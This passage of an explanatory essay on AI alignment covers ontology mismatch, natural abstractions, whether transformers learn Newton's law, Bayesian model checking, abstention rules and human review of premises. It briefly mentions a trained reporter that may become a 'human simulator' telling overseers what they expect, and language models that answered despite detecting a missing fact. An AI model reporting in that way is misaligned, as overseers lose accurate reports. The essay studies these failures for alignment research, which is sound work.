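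The vault example also shows two levels of difficulty in ontology mismatch. In the example itself, a simple translation exists, since anyone who knew where everything was could say whether the diamond was in the vault, but it is hard to make training find that translation when another reporter scores just as well. In a harder case, the human concept might itself split into several concepts. If the system could replace the diamond atom by atom with an identical one, even an honest reporter might have no clear answer to whether "the diamond" was still there.

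### Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

Translation would be easier if people and AI systems tended to form the same concepts. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed in 2021 that they do, and called this the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system, that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this sort, and that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones.

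The effect of the baker's oven across the room depends on its temperature and hardly at all on the position of each air molecule inside it. A person or machine predicting what happens in the room therefore has a reason to track the temperature. If "diamond" and "vault" are like temperature in this way, a good predictor of the world may already have something close to these concepts.

Wentworth and David Lorell later worked out conditions under which two agents' concepts must translate, in *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent variable is one that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose that Ann and Ben each buy a copy of the same newspaper, and either copy may have smudges. Both of them want to explain why the copies are so similar. The day's text is a "natural" latent variable for the two copies because it meets two conditions:

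- Mediation: once someone knows the text, one copy gives no further information about the other, since each picks up its smudges separately.
- Redundancy: anyone can read the text from either copy alone.

Suppose Ann explains the copies with a variable A that meets the first condition, and Ben uses a variable B that meets the second. If they agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe, B must be a function of A, so someone who knows A can work out B. This is because the two copies are independent once the value of A is fixed, but Ben can still read the same value of B from either one. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies, so B has just one possible value for each value of A. If both variables meet both conditions, Ann and Ben can translate in both directions, however differently they think about newspapers.

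Many pairs of observations have no exact natural latent. Suppose two coins each land heads half the time and agree 90% of the time. All four combinations of heads and tails sometimes happen, so any quantity that could be read from either coin alone would have to be the same in all of them, and a constant can't explain why the coins tend to agree. *Natural Latents* states that, in general, an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observations are independent given some quantity that each of them determines exactly.

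The interesting cases usually involve approximate natural latents, which versions of the theorem also cover. For instance, if two people each flip the same bent coin 10,000 times, either can estimate how often it lands heads to within about one percentage point. Once they know the true rate, one person's flips provide no further information about the other's. The rate is therefore close to a natural latent, and people who use different statistics can probably translate each other's estimates.

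These results give the hypothesis a precise form, but they depend on assumptions that may fail in the cases that matter most for AI. The two agents must make the same predictions, whereas the system in the vault is useful and dangerous because it predicts better than its owners. The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into observations. The two clinics show that a sensible concept may also depend on a rule about doses or consent, which not every mind would discover from physics. And a proof that a translation exists doesn't provide a way to find it. Even if the theorem held for "diamond", training could still produce a human simulator.

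Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made related criticisms in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). They argued that the theorems available at the time did not support the claim that different minds converge on the same abstractions. They also thought the research was too imprecise, included too few experiments and had unclear relevance to alignment. The translation theorem partly answers the first criticism by stating when two agents' variables must correspond. Experiments are needed to determine whether the concepts of people and trained networks meet its conditions.

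### Good orbits without the force law

Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for one such concept in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits very accurately. They then asked whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is

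F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The inductive bias probe tests for the law indirectly. It repeatedly trains the network a little further on small sets of artificial data that fit a proposed model of the world, then examines how the network extends them to new cases. A network that has learned to use Newton's laws should extend a few examples in a way that fits those laws. When the researchers trained the network on a few examples of gravitational forces, it predicted other cases poorly. The formulas that best described its predictions were nothing like the inverse-square law and differed from one set of solar systems to another.

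A network can predict a planet's path well without any notion of force. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, decades before Newton explained them by gravity. Someone who can recognise an ellipse from part of its curve can predict where the planet will go next, so Kepler's description is a valid abstraction for this purpose. It becomes invalid for predicting what would happen if the star suddenly lost half its mass. Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would then escape, but a system that extended the old curve would predict that it kept circling.

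The network's predictions may still contain information about gravity. If a planet's positions at three equally spaced times are x₁, x₂ and x₃, its acceleration is roughly (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt², where Δt is the time between them. A physicist could calculate this from accurate predictions and use it to look for the force law. But small errors in the positions can produce large errors in the acceleration, and the test suggests that the network had not organised what it learned so that it could readily use the concept of gravity. This does not prove that no translation exists between the network's concepts and a physicist's, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a good predictor must represent planets as a physicist does.

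*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the law did not appear, even in a network about the size of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on up to 20 billion tokens (the pieces of data that a transformer reads). It reports that the outcome depended on how the network was built and trained. The original network chose each predicted position from a list of tokens, so its design gave it no information about which positions were close together. In the follow-up, the network predicted positions as continuous numbers and trained on slightly noisy data, which made its longer predictions more stable. With these changes it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had done. When the researchers also let it see only the most recent positions, so that it couldn't fit a curve to a long history, it developed internal representations of Newtonian force.

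This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a few simple constraints were enough to lead a general-purpose network to a concept that people use. But the hypothesis is that many kinds of mind will converge on the same concepts, and here fairly small differences in design determined whether a network represented ellipses or forces. Predictive accuracy was not enough to tell the two apart. The researchers could do so because they already knew Newton's law, and they would have had no known answer to look for if the network had been predicting something that nobody yet understood.

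## Whether a system can notice a broken frame, and what it can do

The researchers who looked for Newton's law inside a network already knew the law, so they could compare the network with it. A system that judges its own frame has no known answer to compare it with, and Fauriat argues that no system can make that judgment from the inside.

### The argument that no system can audit its own frame

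The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before a system can infer anything, something has to settle which variables are relevant.
2. Inference can't settle this, because it needs the variables first. The choice comes from earlier knowledge, experience or training.
3. The list of variables is finite, so it leaves things out.
4. Whatever it leaves out doesn't make the error bars wider. It doesn't appear in them at all.
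5. The system's own checks, such as calibration and sensitivity analysis, use the same list.
6. The system therefore can't tell from the inside whether the list is adequate.
7. A separate procedure for judging frames would need its own finite list of things to check, so the problem would return one level up.

Fauriat illustrates this with an old philosophical example about a turkey that is fed every morning. Each meal makes the turkey more confident of the next, so its confidence peaks just before it is slaughtered for the holiday. Its statistics are sound, but it has no category for slaughter. Fauriat says deduction has the same limit, because a proof holds only under the axioms somebody chose.

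The paper discloses that Anthropic's Claude wrote its prose. Fauriat says that most of the substance comes from earlier literature, that he directed and revised the text over many rounds, and that he stands by the result. The paper is a review with no new experiments, so readers can check each step regardless of who wrote the prose.

It is hard to deny that every frame is finite and that its contents came from somewhere. This supports the weak conclusion that a system can't certify its own frame, since it may pass every check it can run and still have left out something important. Fauriat also draws on the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that no search method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. He concludes that no procedure can choose the right frame in every case, though he grants that the theorems themselves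 are narrower than this.

But Fauriat also writes that a reasoning system is "structurally blind to its own blind spots". Read literally, this means that a system can't detect any failure of its frame, which is a much stronger conclusion than the premises support. A check may use the same variables as the frame, but their values come from the world and can contradict everything the frame predicts.

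### A coin that contradicts both hypotheses

The system that allowed a coin only 40% or 60% heads shows how this can happen. After 5,009 heads in 10,000 flips, it was almost certain of 60%. Yet a 60% coin would give about 6,000 heads, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 49.

The actual count is 991 heads, or about 20 standard deviations, below the 6,000 expected from a 60% coin. It is about as far above the 4,000 expected from a 40% coin. In practice, neither coin would produce this record.

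The system can work this out without having thought of a 50% coin, because it needs only its own two hypotheses and the count. More flips make the system falsely certain, but they also make the fault easier to find if the system runs the check. A count of half heads is about 2 standard deviations from either prediction after 100 flips, 6.5 after 1,000 and 20 after 10,000.

The check doesn't reveal what is wrong. A fair coin would explain the record, but so would a coin that landed heads 60% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second.

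### Estimating and criticising

Statisticians have long treated such checks as a separate job from working out probabilities. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, calls the two jobs criticism and estimation. Let A stand for everything a model assumes, θ for an unknown quantity and y for the data. Then

p(y, θ | A) = p(θ | y, A) × p(y | A).

The factor p(θ | y, A) is the usual Bayesian posterior for θ, which assumes A. The factor p(y | A) is the probability of these data under the model, before they were observed. If this probability is very low compared with those of other possible results, that is a reason to doubt A.

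In Box's example, an experimenter expects a success rate of about 20%, with as much confidence as 20 earlier trials would justify, and then runs ten new trials. Box measures surprise by adding the probabilities of all results no more likely than the one that occurred. For three successes he reports a total of 0.42 (his formula gives 0.49), which is unremarkable. For eight successes the total is 0.0013, so the experimenter should doubt the model.

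Bayesian updating works smoothly in both cases. After eight successes, it puts the success rate at about 40%, between the 20% the experimenter expected and the 80% she saw. The standard deviation of her belief rises only from 8.7 to 8.8 percentage points. Someone who saw only the new estimate could not tell that the data had conflicted with the model.

Comparing several models doesn't replace the check. Box imagines three models with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. If the data make a fourth model that nobody had considered a thousand times as probable as the other three together, adding it cuts the favourite's probability to about 0.1%. He thinks examining the favourite's errors would probably have exposed the fault earlier and might have given a clue to the fourth model.

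Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe how checks of this kind improved their own model of American elections. The model first assumed that a higher income made people more likely to vote Republican to the same degree in every state. When they plotted its predictions against survey results, they didn't match. They then let the effect of income vary between states and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election this model also failed, especially when they looked at ethnic groups separately, so they extended it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

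Their usual method is to simulate new datasets from the fitted model and check whether the real one looks like them. A mismatch can count against the model even when nobody has a better one. Physicists knew that Newtonian physics had problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics, partly because Mercury's orbit didn't match its predictions.

Gelman and Shalizi compare Bayesian updating to an agent that works for a scientist. The agent is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, while the scientist knows better and has to check the agent's work. Engineers could build both roles into an AI system, with one component to update beliefs and another to test them against the data. As Fauriat's regress implies, the testing component would also have blind spots, but it would be useful as long as they differed from the updating component's. Fauriat cites Gelman and Shalizi with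 approval and accepts that model checking can bring in new considerations, which is hard to reconcile with the strong conclusion.

Statisticians disagree about whether these checks are part of Bayesian inference. Box, like Gelman and Shalizi, places them outside it, while Kruschke (2013) argues the opposite in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*. But Kruschke agrees that updating alone only shows which of the available values are less bad than the others, so the disagreement matters little here.

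### What past data can't show

A check covers only what someone chose to measure. Suppose a coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails for 10,000 flips. A system that assumes a fair coin with independent flips expects about 5,000 heads and gets exactly 5,000, so counting heads reveals no problem. If it counted how often the result changed from one flip to the next, it would expect about 5,000 changes and find 9,999, but someone has to think of counting them. *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* makes this point more generally.

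This 2012 chapter argues that model checks have little power unless people can narrow down the alternatives. For example, no test can detect every way observations might depend on one another.

*Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (Box, 1979) gives an example of a fault that model fitting can hide. Many methods rely on the assumption that the data contain no freak readings. They choose the parameters that make the leftover errors look most like ordinary noise, which tends to disguise any freak readings. Box advises building in protection beforehand against faults that are both dangerous and hard to detect. This requires statisticians to worry about the right things, which he says they have not always done.

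Some faults leave no trace in past data. The system that couldn't tell easy requests from hard ones had one. Its record of successes and failures fits two descriptions:

- all requests are alike, and each has a 10% chance of going wrong;
- 90% of requests are easy and always go well, while 10% are hard and always go wrong.

If easy and hard requests arrive in random order, both descriptions give exactly the same probability to every possible record, so no test of the record, however long the record is, can favour one over the other. They differ only in what they imply if the customers change. If 40% of requests become hard, about 40 of the next 100 will go wrong, when the system expected ten, give or take three. A check would catch this quickly, but it couldn't have warned of it beforehand.

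An earlier warning has to come from something other than the record. An employee could read some of the requests, or the company could try the system on a different group of customers. These match the two ways Fauriat thinks new considerations can enter. Somebody outside the frame can point them out, or the system can come across them by exploring. A system can explore on its own, although its frame influences where it looks and some experiments are too dangerous to try.

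### Keeping a place for the unknown

A system could also admit from the start that its list of hypotheses is incomplete, and reserve some probability for "none of the above". Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis. To update it, the system has to know how probable the data would be if none of the listed hypotheses were true. Call this probability L, and let M be the average probability that the listed hypotheses give to the data. If the system reserves a share c for the catch-all, the catch-all's probability after the data come in is

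cL / (cL + (1 − c)M).

With 1% in reserve, the results are as follows.

| L compared with M | Probability of "none of the above" after the data |
|---|---|
| One hundredth as large | 0.01% |
| Equal | 1% |
| 100 times as large | 50% |
| 10,000 times as large | 99% |

The result depends heavily on L, but "something else is true" doesn't imply any particular value for it. For the coin, a programmer could assume that every rate of heads is equally likely, which gives each count from 0 to 10,000 a probability of 1 in 10,001. A count of 5,009 is so improbable under both listed hypotheses that the catch-all would easily become the most probable. But "any rate of heads" is another, broader listed hypothesis. It still assumes that the flips are independent, so a system using it would misread the alternating coin.

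Gelman and Shalizi warn that adding a catch-all is more than a minor technical fix. Even if someone could calculate L, the other probabilities would generally change a lot. The catch-all also does little to help the system choose an action, because the system can't predict what an action would achieve in a situation it can't describe.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) propose that when someone discovers a new possibility, the old ones should keep the same probabilities relative to one another. They call this reverse Bayesianism. If a doctor gives two diagnoses 60% and 40%, then learns of a third and gives it 10%, the others fall to 54% and 36%. The theory doesn't determine how much probability the new diagnosis should get. In later work, they allow for people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine and who attach some value to that prospect.

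Keeping the ratios makes sense when the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones, but otherwise it can be hard to apply. Suppose the system watching the coin learns that its counter may record one tail in six as a head. A 40% coin would then produce 40% + 60%/6 = 50% recorded heads, which fits the record very well. A 60% coin would produce about 67%, which fits even worse than before. The odds were more than 1,000 to one in favour of the 60% coin, but they should now favour the 40% coin.

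Karni and Vierø's rule can handle this if the old possibilities were "a 60% coin with an accurate counter" and "a 40% coin with an accurate counter", since the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. But the system had never distinguished the coin from the counter, so its old hypotheses merged cases that now need separate treatment. Somebody has to decide what those hypotheses meant before the rule can apply.

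### Declining to answer

C. K. Chow, an early researcher in pattern recognition, worked out when a system should abstain. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a right answer. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for giving it is 1 − p, so the system should answer only if p is above 90%. No other rule has a lower expected penalty if the probabilities are right. A machine that reads postcodes can use this rule to pass smudged digits to a clerk.

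However, p is the system's confidence within its frame. If, after 10,000 flips, someone asks the system which way the fair coin leans, it will be more than 90% sure of an answer in about 96% of runs. All those answers are wrong because the coin doesn't lean. The system's average loss is about 0.96, whereas it would be 0.1 if the system always abstained.

A model check would largely fix this. The system would also abstain whenever the count was more than three standard deviations from what its most probable hypothesis predicts. It would then abstain on practically every run with the fair coin. With a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the check would wrongly make it abstain only about once in 370 runs. The check wouldn't help with a hidden mix that hasn't changed yet. It also wouldn't be enough for the language models that had already detected a missing fact and answered anyway.

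### Preparing for worse odds

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, also economists, developed a method for people who distrust their own model. Instead of its expected value, an action gets the score

−k ln E[exp(−u/k)],

where u is the gain or loss, E is the average under the model's probabilities, and k is larger the more the decider trusts them. The score is the same as if an imaginary opponent could replace the probabilities with worse ones, but had to give the decider k points for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from the originals. When k is small, the opponent can afford large changes.

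Acting gains 10 points on an easy request and loses 20 on a hard one, and declining scores 0. The results below are for 10% hard requests.

| k | Share of hard requests under the opponent's probabilities | Score for acting |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (full trust) | 10% | +7.0 |
| 100 | 13% | +6.6 |
| 10 | 69% | −0.7 |

The agent acts when k is 100 and declines when k is 10, switching at about 10.7. The cautious agent is already declining when the share of hard requests rises to 40%, so it has a protection that no check of past data could provide.

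Choosing k is difficult. Hansen and Sargent suggest setting it so that the opponent's probabilities would be hard to tell from the originals with the available data. In a record of 100 requests, a true share of 13% is easy to confuse with one of 10%, but a share of 69% is not. By this standard, k = 100 is reasonable and k = 10 is far too cautious. But the record only shows how well the company knows the old mix, not how far the mix could move. If 40% of requests were hard, the agent with k = 100 would lose 2 points per request.

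The opponent also can't add outcomes to the list. Suppose one request in 100, until now counted among the hard ones, leads to a lawsuit that costs 1,000 points. The true average is then

0.9 × 10 − 0.09 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −2.8.

If the frame doesn't include lawsuits, the agent with k = 100 still gives acting a score of +6.6. Adding them lowers the score to about −540. The method is extremely cautious about rare disasters, but only those the frame includes.

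### Using more than one frame

A system that held several frames could use variables that any one of them lacked. Richard Ngo, in *Frames in context*, argues that it can't do this just by giving each frame a probability, because frames overlap and are often partly right, while Bayesian hypotheses are mutually exclusive and either true or false. He imagines an economist and an environmentalist debating climate change. The economist may be better at predicting the effects of many particular policies, while the environmentalist makes a few large predictions and considers most of the economist's measures irrelevant. If someone scored both on a single list of questions, the choice of questions could determine who did better.

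Ngo's tentative alternative works partly like a betting market. Frames earn money by making better predictions than the market price. Suppose the price implies a 50% chance that the bakery will sell out tomorrow, so a bet that returns $1 if it does costs 50 cents. A frame that includes the events calendar of the hall next door can profit by buying that bet only before a concert. Frames also bid to influence decisions, then spend their earnings on deciding which values to judge those decisions by. A variable that appears in only one frame could therefore affect what the system does.

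But a market pays only on questions that somebody eventually settles. If nobody counts the customers who leave without bread, a frame that predicts their number correctly earns nothing for it, and the frame based on the sales book keeps its money because it still predicts recorded sales perfectly. Using several frames helps when they disagree about something the system will observe.

Ngo calls the market idea his best guess at a formal version and offers no experiments. A commenter on the essay asks how a frame differs from a model or a hypothesis, because if it doesn't, the system could average over frames in the ordinary way. Ngo also concedes that the more broadly a frame is defined, the harder it is to say how it should guide action.

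### Asking people to challenge the premises

People may know about variables that appear in none of a system's frames. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) proposes a way for language-model assistants to use that knowledge. The assistant lists the premises behind each decision and marks each one as draft, contested, committed or rejected. A premise is "load-bearing" if the decision depends on it. Separate software blocks the action until every load-bearing premise is committed. To be committed, a premise needs evidence that meets the human expert's standard. The expert can override the block, but the software records the risk. The language model can propose changes to the list but can't approve them, so a persuasive explanation doesn't count as evidence.

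Jain illustrates the proposal with a physics teacher who asks an assistant for practice questions on Newton's third law. A student scores 85%, above the teacher's target of 80%, but can't explain why the forces are equal or apply the idea to swimming. The teacher had assumed that a good score shows understanding. Under the proposal, the assistant would mark this premise as contested and suggest a better test, such as having the student teach the idea back, before the class moved on.

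The response depends on what has failed. People reconsider a goal, investigate a causal belief, or negotiate a new standard of evidence, as the teacher would have to. The rule would have suited Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, which assumed that the computers had no internet access. The software would have blocked the exercises until there was evidence for that premise, but only if someone had listed it as load-bearing.

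Jain reports no experiment, but predicts that under the proposal teams would reach decisions of the same quality faster, judge better when to trust an assistant, and reopen fewer settled questions. Jain also cites a meta-analysis in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of them was better alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. People can also be wrong, like the remote worker who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

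Constant questions would waste the expert's time, so the assistant is supposed to ask only when the answer could change the decision and is worth the interruption. Suppose the company has 1,000 requests to handle and believes there is a 10% chance that the share of hard ones has risen to 40%. If it acts without asking, it expects to earn 0.9 × 7,000 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 6,100 points. If a staff member first finds out whether the share has risen, the company can decline the requests if it has. It then expects to earn 0.9 × 7,000 = 6,300 points, so asking is worth up to 200 points.

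If the company had put the chance at 0.1%, asking would have been worth only 2 points. This test has the same weakness as Chow's rule, because it gives almost no value to checking a premise that the system wrongly treats as near certain. Regular checks that don't depend on the system's confidence avoid this problem, although they sometimes interrupt people unnecessarily.

### What caution costs

The more checks a system runs, the more often it raises a false alarm. If it runs 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, then when nothing is wrong, at least one will still go off 64% of the time. Staff who get a false alarm on most days may start ignoring all alarms.

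An agent can lose far more by refusing to act. If the agent with k = 10 declines every request, it gives up 7 points per request while the old mix lasts and saves 2 points per request after 40% become hard. Declining everything therefore raises its total score only if the mix has changed for more than 78% of the requests it handles.

The company would lose far fewer points by watching for failures. About eight of the first 20 requests after the change would go wrong, and acting on all 20 would lose about 40 points. With the old mix of requests, only about one in 2,400 batches of 20 would have eight or more failures. The company could let the system act, pause it after a batch like that, and have someone read the requests to find out what had changed. Reading them might also reveal a way for the system to recognise the hard ones.

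This works because each mistake is small and the company finds out about it quickly. It would be a poor way to learn about lawsuits, because the company would have to wait for eight of them. Fauriat similarly advises exploring where a mistake does little harm and can be undone, and leaving a margin for the unexpected where the stakes are high or the action can't be reversed. For example, the company could let the system handle refunds and have a lawyer review anything that might end in court, but somebody would still have to recognise those requests.
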